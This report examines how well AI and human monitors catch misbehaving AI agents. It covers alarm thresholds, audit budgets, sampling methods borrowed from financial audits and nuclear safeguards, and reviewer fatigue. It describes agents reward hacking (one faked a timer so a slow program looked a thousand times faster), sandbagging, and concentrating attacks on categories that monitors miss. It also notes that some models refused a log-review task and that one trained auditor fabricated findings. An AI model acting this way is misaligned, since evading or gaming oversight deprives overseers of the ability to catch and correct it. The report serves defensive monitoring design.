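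### Newer monitors and weaker ones

A year after MALT came out, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests. It used GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

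The sandbagging figure has barely changed from METR's 78%. This suggests that some of these transcripts contain too little evidence for any monitor to detect the sandbagging. If the main problem had been that older monitors were not capable enough, a year of progress should have raised the figure more.

The improvement on reward hacking is harder to interpret. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, GPT-5 caught 98%. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so the rise from 87% can't be due to a newer model. METR had run it with extended reasoning switched off, and a different setting may explain part of the gap. A hit rate applies to a specific combination of model, settings and instructions, so a company that changes any of them should measure again.

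OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so three in five flags are false. If the monitor was running at a 5% false alarm rate, misbehaviour must have occurred in roughly 3% or 4% of transcripts. If only one transcript in a thousand were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 50 false alarms for every catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where a company must catch nearly every case. Estimation works because the errors can largely cancel out. If a monitor flags a share q of all transcripts, including a share h of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the true share of harmful transcripts is about (q − f)/(h − f). With q at 8%, f at 5% and h at 80%, the estimate is 4%. If f was really 6%, it drops to 2.7%. For misbehaviour as rare as one case in a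 thousand, a small error in f would shift the estimate by more than the true rate, so their optimism applies mainly to fairly common behaviour.

A weaker monitor generally does worse. On reward hacking, METR puts the area for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, between 0.79 and 0.89, against 0.96 for the best monitor. The bell-curve formula implies that, to catch 80% of cases, the best monitor would raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 harmless transcripts and o4-mini between 190 and 380. These estimates are rough because the formula fits even the best monitor imperfectly, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also found that more capable monitors catch more, although even strong ones sometimes miss things that a person would probably notice.

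Testing a monitor is still better than judging it by its size. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and uncover behaviours that the researchers had planted. It matched the much larger Opus 4.6. Under simpler training schemes, the small model had learned to fabricate alarming findings, and the researchers had to include harmless targets in the training to keep false alarms low. Questioning a model is a different task from reading transcripts, so the result may not carry over, but it is a good reason to test a small monitor before rejecting it. It also supports measuring the false-alarm rate alongside the hit rate, because a monitor can reach a perfect hit rate by flagging everything.

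### What limits a monitor

A monitor may lack the knowledge it needs to recognize bad behavior. In one MALT transcript, the agent says it can't reach the required accuracy and stops with about half of its token allowance unused. METR could label this as giving up because it knew that people and other models had completed the task. A monitor that reads only the transcript doesn't have that information and may reasonably conclude that the agent honestly failed. The operator can fix this gap by telling the monitor which tasks are feasible. But extra information doesn't always help. Telling the monitors which model they were watching made no difference to how well they detected sandbagging.

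Length is another problem. METR found that monitors of middling ability missed more in long transcripts. Splitting a transcript into chunks makes each piece manageable, but a monitor that reads one chunk at a time may not connect a file the agent created with a command that used it hours later. When METR investigated a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long.

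In other cases, the evidence isn't in the record. An agent that quietly imitates a weaker model may produce a transcript that looks the same as an honest poor performance. METR suggests that catching this could require comparing the agent's results across many tasks. The agent's reasoning often supplies the missing evidence, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading it can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Taylor and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, regard reasoning as the most informative signal available today and monitoring actions alone as a minimum. But reasoning can also mislead, and Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, describes research in which monitoring failed when the reasoning was the main clue.

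A monitor may also adopt the agent's point of view. METR used AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the Hugging Face transcripts. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". This is an investigator's impression without a reported rate, but it is consistent with Anthropic's decision to remove the agent's prose from what its monitor reads. A tester can measure the effect by scoring the same transcripts with and without the agent's explanations, though removing them also removes useful evidence.

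A monitor that stays the same can still detect less over time, because the agents it monitors change. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* judged that existing techniques largely worked well but identified more than twenty ways in which they could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, although the evidence comes from indirect measures. A hit rate measured on last year's agent may therefore overstate the monitor's hit rate on this year's agent.

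### Beyond the monitor's ability, or a lapse?

If the retailer's monitor misses an attack, the attack may have been *beyond its ability*, meaning that this monitor rarely or never catches attacks of that kind. Or the miss may have been a *lapse*, meaning that the monitor usually catches them but failed this time.

Only a lapse is a fault in the monitor's performance. A smoke alarm that doesn't react to carbon monoxide is working properly, and if it was the only alarm in a room with a gas boiler, whoever chose it made the mistake. If tests had shown that the monitor misses nearly all sandbagging when it can't see the agent's reasoning, everyone should have expected another such miss, and the people to question are those who chose the monitor and accepted the risk.

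A single missed attack doesn't prove that the monitor has become worse. A monitor with an 87% hit rate misses about one attack in eight, and whoever accepted that rate also accepted those misses. Five misses in ten similar attacks would be stronger evidence of a decline, because the chance of five or more would be only about 0.5% if the hit rate were still 87% and the misses were independent.

To tell the two kinds of miss apart, an investigator can rerun the monitor on exactly the same input, because a language model's answers usually vary from run to run. The investigator can then run a stronger monitor on that input. The table gives some possible results from 20 runs of each monitor.

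| Flags from this monitor | Flags from a stronger monitor | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | A lapse |
| 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 | An attack near the limit of this monitor's ability |
| 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Beyond this monitor's ability, though the evidence was there |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Too little evidence in the record, or beyond both monitors |

Twenty runs are enough to estimate roughly how often the monitor flags the attack. If it never does, its chance of flagging the attack on any one run is probably below 14%, since a monitor with a 14% chance would miss the attack 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

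The stronger monitor should get the same instructions and no hint that an attack took place. The investigator should also run it on harmless transcripts and set its threshold to give the same false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything would catch this attack too. Some strong models may refuse the task, as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did when asked to assess the logs in Hall and Thompson's study, which kept METR's original instructions so that the results would be comparable.

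Rerunning a monitor on one transcript can mislead, because the monitor may miss that transcript 20 times out of 20 and still catch most others like it. METR's early tests suggest that repeated misses could be common. Having monitors vote several times on each transcript worked no better than having them give a single score from 0 to 10. If most misses had been random, the extra votes should have helped more. An investigator should therefore also try similar attacks and change one thing at a time in the original input.

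One of METR's own examples would be a good candidate. An agent had to speed up a program, but instead altered the clock so that the program would seem about a thousand times faster to the scorer. The monitor, o4-mini, had been specifically instructed to look for tampering with the scoring, but it gave the transcript a 0 and stated that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

A single score can't show why o4-mini missed the trick, though METR treats the miss as a failure to notice something obvious, and it does look like a lapse. If o4-mini catches the trick in most reruns, the miss was a lapse. If it catches the trick only when given the few relevant lines alone, the transcript was probably too long for it. If it misses the trick even then, it may not understand the code, and the job needed a better monitor.

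## Setting the alarm threshold and spending the audit budget

Unless the protocol blocks flagged actions automatically, an alarm can stop an action only if someone reads it. A company that relies on human reviewers should therefore choose its threshold and audit budget together, because the threshold determines how many alarms the reviewers have to read.

### One week at the retailer

Suppose the retailer's agents take 100,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful. Its reviewers can read 200 actions a week and recognise 60% of the harmful ones they read. The monitoring lead is choosing between two thresholds. At threshold A, the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, which is close to the best sandbagging result on METR's transcripts. At threshold B, which is much higher, it flags an assumed 40% of harmful actions and 0.2% of harmless ones.

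Threshold A produces about 5,008 flags, 8 of them on attacks. The reviewers have time to read 4% of these. If they pick at random, they read 0.32 attacks in an average week and catch 0.19. Threshold B produces about 204 flags, 4 of them on attacks. The reviewers have time to read nearly all of these, so they read 3.9 attacks and catch 2.4.

| What happens to the ten attacks | Threshold A | Threshold B |
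|---|---|---|
| The monitor lets it pass | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| The monitor flags it, but nobody reads the alarm | 7.68 | 0.08 |
| A reviewer reads the alarm but doesn't recognise the attack | 0.13 | 1.57 |
| A reviewer catches it | 0.19 | 2.35 |

At threshold B the monitor misses three times as many attacks as at threshold A, but the protocol catches about twelve times as many. Missed attacks also leave different evidence under the two thresholds. Under A, an investigator would find an unopened alarm in the log for most of them. The mistake was to pair threshold A with this audit budget. The reviewers were not at fault, because no team of that size could have read 5,008 alarms.

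The low base rate explains the result. Under A, one flag in 626 is an attack, and under B one in 51. When there are more flags than reviews, the number of attacks caught is the number of reviews, times the share of flags that are attacks, times the share of those attacks that reviewers recognise. For A this is 200 × 1/626 × 0.6, or 0.19. A higher hit rate helps only if it raises the share of flags that are attacks, and false alarms can easily cancel the gain. Even a 1% false alarm rate would give the retailer 1,000 false alarms a week, five times what its reviewers can read.

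B would catch more attacks than A even if its hit rate were well below the assumed 40%. The bell-curve model from the previous section, fitted to threshold A, gives B a hit rate of about 35%, at which the reviewers would catch 2.0 attacks a week. B's hit rate would have to fall to about 3% for A to catch as many. The number of attacks also has little effect on the comparison. With one attack a week instead of ten, B still catches about twelve times as many as A.

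A threshold can also be too high. If the monitor flagged 20% of attacks and 0.05% of harmless actions, the reviewers would have 52 alarms to read and time for another 148, and they would catch 1.2 attacks. The best threshold is roughly the one that produces enough alarms to fill the budget. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a paper on testing monitors for misuse, likewise bases the acceptable false alarm rate on review capacity. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read a model's internal activity, defines the problem formally as finding the threshold with the highest hit rate whose false alarm rate stays within the limit. For the retailer, the limit is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%.

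Nearly all of the retailer's traffic is harmless, so it can find this threshold from its ordinary logs by choosing the score that about 200 actions a week exceed. A test set is less useful for this. At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, METR's 1,014 confirmed harmless transcripts would produce only about two false alarms, which is too few to measure the rate reliably. But the retailer still needs labelled attacks to measure the hit rate at that threshold.

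Alarms also need to be counted across the whole protocol. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, gives the example of seven detectors, each set to a 10% false alarm rate, that together send 47% of cases to review. The overall rate can also be low while one team's is high. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions and set off 200 false alarms, a rate of 0.2%. If the database team's agents take 5,000 of those actions but set off 150 of the false alarms, that team's rate is 3%, and its staff may well stop taking alarms seriously. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* suggests setting a limit for the worst-affected group or giving each group its own budget, though it did not have enough data on several groups to test this.

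### Reading the most suspicious alarms first

Under threshold A, the reviewers miss most of the flagged attacks because they pick alarms at random. If the monitor gives scores, they can instead read the 5,008 flags from the highest score down. When A and B are two thresholds on the same monitor, the 204 actions above B are also the 204 highest-scoring flags under A, so the reviewers would read almost the same actions under either threshold and catch about 2.4 attacks. Sorting also works better when traffic is uneven. A fixed threshold might produce 150 alarms one week and 400 the next, but reviewers who sort actions by score can read the top 200 every week.

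Sorting recovers much of the loss, but rarely all of it. A monitor that only answers yes or no gives reviewers nothing to sort by, and one that gives many actions the same top score helps little more. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this second problem a *saturation floor*. If 1% of harmless actions get the highest possible score, no threshold that flags anything can have a false alarm rate below 1%. If this happens at the retailer and 60% of attacks also get the top score, about 1,006 actions will share it. Reviewers would have to choose 200 of them at random, and would catch 0.7 attacks on average. Such ties could be common, because the monitors in METR's tests rarely used the scores between 0 and 10. A retailer in this position should probably have the monitor compare the tied actions before anybody reads them.

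The other difficulty is that if reviewers wait until the end of the week to sort the alarms, an attack on Monday will already have succeeded, but on Monday they don't know how suspicious Friday's worst action will be. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore treats sending a case to a person as a decision made under a budget while events are still unfolding. The retailer could sort its alarms every day and read the top 40 on each of five working days. Or it could set a threshold from last week's scores, read each alarm above it as it arrives, and keep some reviews in reserve in case Friday brings more suspicious actions. Both methods would catch slightly fewer attacks than a perfect weekly ranking, but sooner.

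### The cost of each kind of error

Some monitors block actions without asking anyone, so no audit budget limits their alarms. To set the threshold for such a monitor, the retailer has to compare the cost of the two errors. Let C_false be the cost of blocking a harmless action, C_miss the cost of letting an attack through, and p the probability that a particular action is harmful. Blocking the action costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and letting it pass costs p × C_miss. Blocking is at least as cheap when

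(1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_miss

Moving the terms with p to one side gives C_false ≤ p × (C_false + C_miss), and so the monitor should block the action when

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general rule that also accounts for the costs of correct decisions. It can be right to act as if an event were happening even when it probably isn't. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

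If blocking a harmless action wastes $10 of work and an attack costs $50,000, the monitor should block any action with at least a 0.02% chance of being harmful. Between thresholds A and B there are 4 attacks and about 4,800 harmless actions, so an average action in this range has a 0.083% chance of being harmful. The monitor should block these actions, so A is now the better threshold. Its errors cost about $150,000 a week, compared with about $302,000 for B. B becomes cheaper only if an attack costs less than about $12,000.

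So threshold A is a bad choice when a small team reviews the monitor's alarms, but it may be a good one when the same monitor blocks actions by itself. Whether a 5% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag.

The same reasoning can show whether an audit budget is too small. Suppose each review costs $20. Reading all the flags under A, instead of only those above B, would take about 4,800 more reviews a week, cost $96,000, and catch about 2.4 more attacks, or one for every $40,000. If an attack really costs $50,000, the retailer should hire the reviewers. If the operations director refuses, the company is in effect saying that preventing an attack is worth less than $40,000, and someone should be willing to take responsibility for that figure.

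The audit budget can pay for better reviews as well as more of them. In the bell-curve model, doubling the reviews to 400 a week and lowering the threshold to match would raise the number of attacks caught from 2.0 a week to 2.6. Keeping 200 reviews but helping reviewers recognise 80% of attacks would raise it to 2.7. At that recognition rate, even 100 reviews a week would catch 2.1 attacks. A retailer could therefore give each reviewer twice as long per alarm without catching fewer attacks, if the extra time improved recognition that much.

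Costs also differ between actions. In Elkan's card example, the loss from approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment. At the retailer, deleting the order database could cost $1 million and defacing a test page perhaps $1,000. With C_false at $10, the monitor should block the deletion when the probability of an attack reaches 0.001%, and the defacement when it reaches about 1%. Reviewers should give priority to alarms with the highest product of probability and possible loss, which may not be the ones with the highest suspicion scores.

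A suspicion score of 80 out of 100 does not mean the action has an 80% chance of being harmful. Even a score that matched the true probabilities in testing will be wrong in use if the base rate is different. Elkan gives a formula for correcting this, which is easiest to follow using odds. Suppose half the actions in the test set were harmful, and the monitor gives an action a 99% probability of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. In the retailer's traffic, the odds that an action is harmful before the monitor scores it are 1 to 9,999, compared with 1 to 1 in the test set. The corrected odds are therefore 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%.

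The correction assumes that attacks in real use look like those in the test set, but an attacker has good reason to make them look different. When scores rank cases well but are poor estimates of probability, Elkan recommends finding a threshold by experiment. The retailer would lower the threshold in steps, record what reviewers find at each step, and stop when the extra attacks caught no longer justify the extra reviews. At ten attacks a week, evidence would accumulate slowly, so the retailer would have to add its own test attacks.

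A fixed false alarm budget implies a price for a serious attack, as the example of the operations director shows, even though nobody has to name one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses such a budget in its experiments without measuring what false alarms cost. Some people will object that nobody can put a price on a serious attack, but it seems better to argue about a rough figure than to leave it implicit.

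### Checking actions the monitor let pass

The reviewers could also check some unflagged actions. Under threshold B, 6 of the 99,796 unflagged actions are attacks, or one in about 16,600. A flagged action is more than 300 times as likely to be an attack. If the team moved 20 of its 200 weekly reviews from flagged actions to randomly chosen unflagged ones, it would catch one extra attack about every 27 years but lose up to one catch a month among the flagged actions.

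Random checks of the actions the monitor did not flag are worth doing because they can show what it misses. The alarm queue can't show this, since it contains only flagged actions. Small random samples, however, show less than people tend to expect.

Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, covers sampling in its standard *AS 2315*. In one example, an auditor can tolerate errors in up to 5% of items and finds none in a sample of 60. The auditor may conclude that the true error rate is probably below 5%, since a rate of 5% would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time.

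At 20 random checks a week, the retailer would have done 1,040 after a year. If all were clean and the reviewers never overlooked an attack, it could conclude with the same confidence that fewer than about 290 attacks a week were going unflagged. Because the reviewers recognise only 60% of attacks, the limit is about 480. The true number is 6. Random checks can reveal a blind spot that affects a lot of activity, but they can't confirm that rare attacks are absent, so most of the evidence about rare attacks has to come from red-team tests.

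The retailer can improve its sample by dividing it into groups, as the PCAOB recommends. The 4,804 or so actions with scores between thresholds A and B contain 4 attacks, while the 94,992 below A contain 2. An action in the first group is about 40 times as likely to be an attack, so the retailer should spend most of its random checks there and a few on the second group. It should then estimate the misses in each group separately and add them up, because pooling the groups would make the monitor look much worse than it is.

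A projection can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. An auditor who checks every twentieth item and finds $3,000 of overstatements multiplies by 20 and projects $60,000. If the retailer found one attack in a random sample of 20 unflagged actions, the same method would project almost 5,000 missed attacks a week. That estimate would be far too uncertain to report, but finding the attack would be a strong reason to check many more actions that week.

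The PCAOB also warns that auditors cannot find omitted entries by sampling the entries in the books. Likewise, the retailer cannot find gaps in coverage by sampling the monitor's log, however many reviews it pays for. It has to sample an independent record, such as the servers' own list of commands, and check whether each sampled command reached the monitor.

Random checks do better against repeated attacks. If people read a share a of all actions at random, each attack has a probability of 1 − a of escaping them. All of k attacks escape with probability (1 − a)^k, so the probability of reading at least one is

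1 − (1 − a)^k

With an audit rate *a* of 1%, reviewers have a 1% chance of reading any given attack, but a 63% chance of reading at least one of a hundred. If they recognise 60% of the attacks they read, the chance of catching at least one falls to 45%. The true figure may be lower, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a trick will probably miss it every time.

A 1% random check is useful when harm builds up gradually and one catch is enough for the retailer to withdraw the agent. However, an average of 99 attacks go unread before reviewers read one, so the check offers hardly any protection when a single action can do the damage.

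### Combining layers of checks

Auditors decide how much to test by multiplying probabilities. In the PCAOB's model,

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that a serious misstatement goes undetected. IR is the risk that one would arise if the company had no controls, and CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to stop it. AP is the risk that broad checks on the figures miss it, and TD is the risk that detailed tests miss it too. An auditor chooses an acceptable AR and works out how good the detailed tests must be. If AR is 5%, IR is 100%, CR is 50% and AP is 30%, TD can be as high as 33%.

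PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) adds that when misstatements are more likely, auditors must reduce the chance of missing them. This rule also applies well to AI monitoring. Giving the retailer's agent access to customer payments would raise the inherent risk, so the retailer should improve its monitoring or reviews first, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Copying the multiplication of miss rates is riskier. At threshold A, the monitor misses 20% of attacks and the reviewers miss 40% of those they read. The reviewers see only what the monitor flags, so the retailer has to multiply the success rates instead. Even if the reviewers read all 5,008 alarms, the protocol would catch 80% × 60%, or 48%, of attacks and miss 52%. With only 200 random reviews, it misses 98%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 20% × 40%, or 8%, which would be correct if the reviewers read every action independently of the monitor.

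Another part of the PCAOB's sampling standard fits this case better. When reducing a risk takes a combination of controls, auditors should treat the combination as a single procedure and count a failure in any part. The standard also says that its risk model is not meant as a complete formula, and that an auditor can check every item and still miss a misstatement. Even if the retailer's reviewers read all 100,000 actions, they would catch only six of the ten attacks.

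### Detection targets in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA, the international agency that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, begins with the loss it wants to detect. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which somebody might make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors then choose a sample large enough to give them a set chance of detecting the diversion of that much. The basic formula is

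n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where n is the number of items to check, N is the total number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items that the diverter would have to tamper with. This is the formula for repeated attacks solved for the sample size. The usual targets are detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. The table applies them to the retailer's 100,000 actions, with D as the number of harmful actions an agent would need to do serious damage.

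| Harmful actions needed | Random reviews for 20% | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,697 | 20,568 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 |

With 200 random reviews, the retailer just misses the lowest target against an agent that needs a hundred harmful actions, and has almost no chance of catching one that needs a single action. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every attack they read. The IAEA similarly warns that inspectors may miss a target if their measurements do not identify every defective item.

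The retailer could define a significant quantity of its own, such as the theft of 1,000 customer records or the loss of the order system for a day, and work out the fewest actions that could cause it. If one or two would be enough, the retailer should limit the agent's access or check every such action, because sampling will not protect it.

Inspectors also plan for the worst case. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain that a diverter can take a lot from a few items or a little from many, and the IAEA reports the detection probability for whichever choice is hardest to detect. They also consider a diverter who takes several kinds of material. In their invented but realistic example of a uranium enrichment plant, the diverter does best by taking about a fifth of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium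 and the rest from the enriched uranium, which inspectors would detect only 11.2% of the time. The diverter's best mixture is never easier to detect than diversion of a single kind of material, and may be harder.

A monitor's average hit rate can hide the same weakness. Suppose that threshold B's 40% comes from a test in which seven in ten attacks were crude deletions, with a hit rate of 55%, and the rest were subtle changes to code, with a hit rate of 5%. An agent that attacks deliberately could use only subtle changes. The protocol would then catch about 3% of its attacks, compared with 24% in the original example. Reporting the hit rate for the worst category makes sense, but that figure depends on how finely the tester divides the categories, and if each contains very few attacks, one will look bad by chance.

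How soon to audit should also depend on how quickly a missed attack could do harm. The IAEA estimates that plutonium metal could be made into a weapon component in 7 to 10 days and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months, and it uses such estimates to decide how often to inspect. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on inspection theory, similarly bases its model on a critical time within which inspectors must find a violation. The retailer can sort its risks the same way. A weekly review might be soon enough for a hidden flaw in code that won't go live for a month, but too late for a command that deletes the order database.

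### Why deterrence may not carry over

In the weekly example, the agent attacks ten times regardless of what the retailer does. Game theorists instead assume that the opponent responds to the inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which an inspector has limited resources and the opponent can manipulate the data to hide a violation. Often the inspector cares more about deterring the violation than catching it.

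Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on public transport as an example. A passenger who considers only money gains nothing by dodging the fare if the chance of a check times the fine is at least the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the operator has to check only 5% of journeys. Avenhaus reports that the figures for Munich came close to meeting this rule, although regular fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

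His model of arms control is similar. A state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if the inspectors catch it, so it complies if the probability of detection exceeds d/(b + d). At threshold B, the retailer catches about 24% of attacks, enough to deter an attacker whose penalty was more than about 3.3 times its gain. False alarms weaken this effect because a party that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. Avenhaus also shows that an inspector can do better by announcing the inspection policy in advance, provided the other side believes it.

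All of this works only if the other side wants to avoid the penalty. The passenger pays the fine personally, but it is unclear what an AI agent would lose. The retailer can end the agent's session or stop using the agent, and the developer can retrain it. An agent with long-term goals might hold back to avoid this. An agent has little to lose if it expects its developer to replace it next month, or if it can achieve its goal with a single action. A hijacked agent may follow the planted instructions without weighing the risk.

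For audits to deter an agent, it also needs some idea of how likely it is to be caught. Train passengers see inspectors and hear about fines from friends, but an agent may begin each session with no memory of what happened after the last one, and may know nothing about the retailer's audits unless somebody tells it. Retraining an agent after a catch may well change its behavior, but it does so by altering the agent rather than deterring it, and could also produce an agent that hides its attacks better.

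When the retailer decides how much to spend on reviews, it should count only the attacks it expects to catch, not the ones it hopes to deter. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test might also behave better if it believed that people could check any of its actions, but that depends on the model's motives, which the retailer is unsure of.

In work on inspection games, Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable, because violations will also concentrate there. The retailer has the same reason to concentrate reviews on its most valuable systems if the agent chooses its targets deliberately, whether or not the risk of being caught deters the agent.

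Deterrence should also still work on the people around the agent. A manager who knows that a colleague will check a random few of this month's exceptions to the block rules has a reason to be careful with all of them. A supplier that must pay compensation if it hides a known fault in its monitor has a reason to disclose the fault, even if the retailer can investigate only a handful of misses a year.

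## Finding out what human reviewers catch

The retailer's weekly figures assumed that reviewers recognise 60% of the attacks they read. This rate needs as much testing as the monitor's hit rate. A plan that assumes reviewers catch every attack they read sets the rate at 100%, far above what the evidence on human reviewers supports.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who ask people to find objects in pictures. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in the miss rate when targets are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

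Prevalence is the base rate among the items a person looks at. The retailer's reviewers look only at alarms, where prevalence is about 2% under threshold B and 0.16% under threshold A.

People might miss rare targets because they have become worse at recognising them, or because they have become reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

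d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

*Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well someone tells targets from everything else. The *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence they require before reporting a target, much like a monitor's threshold. The criterion can change while d′ stays the same.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition where 40–60% of trials had a target and one where 1–30% did. The criterion was on average 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower, which could easily be chance. The direction of the criterion shift is much more certain than its size, which may be overestimated because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the roughly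 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

The shift was nearly one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. People who are told almost every time that they were right and nothing was there come to expect nothing. A programmer approving commands gets a rough version of this feedback, since nothing bad follows most approvals. Someone who reviews transcripts may not learn for months whether their verdicts were right. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks in which people without feedback did the opposite by widening a category as examples of it became rarer. Deciding whether a command is malicious is arguably closer to sorting than to searching a picture, so it's hard to say how far the shift carries over to reviewing transcripts.

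Training does not seem to remove the problem. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport screeners). The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

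The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but one would expect radiologists to take more care with apparently real patients. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which was not a statistically significant difference. With these figures, the formulas give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, and a sensitivity of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic. Fifty cancers are too few for precise estimates, but Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also interpret the data as showing a loss of sensitivity. The average from the meta-analysis may therefore understate the loss of sensitivity in difficult professional work.

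Inattention may partly explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, repeatedly asked 60 people during a letter search whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The study relied on people's own reports and did not control when their minds wandered, so it cannot establish that mind wandering caused the misses. However, *Error-prone states in visual search*, a reanalysis of several data sets, found that errors tend to come soon after other errors, as one would expect if attention lapses for a while. Breaks and short shifts would help with such lapses.

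People may be far more likely to miss a target when it is extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, attacks would be almost that rare among the alarms under threshold A. If the retailer's reviewers recognised only 27% of them, they would catch fewer than 0.1 attacks a week instead of 0.19.

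### One dangerous command in a coding session

Nobody in those experiments was reading code. A study Anthropic published in August 2026 came much closer to that task. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work, and partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode's monitor blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

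Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining counts follow:

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Putting the testers behind the monitor would have stopped six of the 116 commands that the monitor let through, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the monitor had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. The commands that got past the monitor were probably harder for people too. A designer who treats human and monitor misses as independent will therefore overestimate how many commands the pair can catch.

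Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. This looks like *approval fatigue*, a habit of approving without reading that grows with repetition. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

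Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because if one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do read and object when a decision seems worth their attention, although plans also leave more room for differences of taste. For shell commands, 62% of users have at some point avoided the requests by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again".

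The testers were probably less careful than people at work, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. However, they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The task should also have been easier than catching a real attack, because the command was clearly dangerous and a real attacker would try to disguise it.

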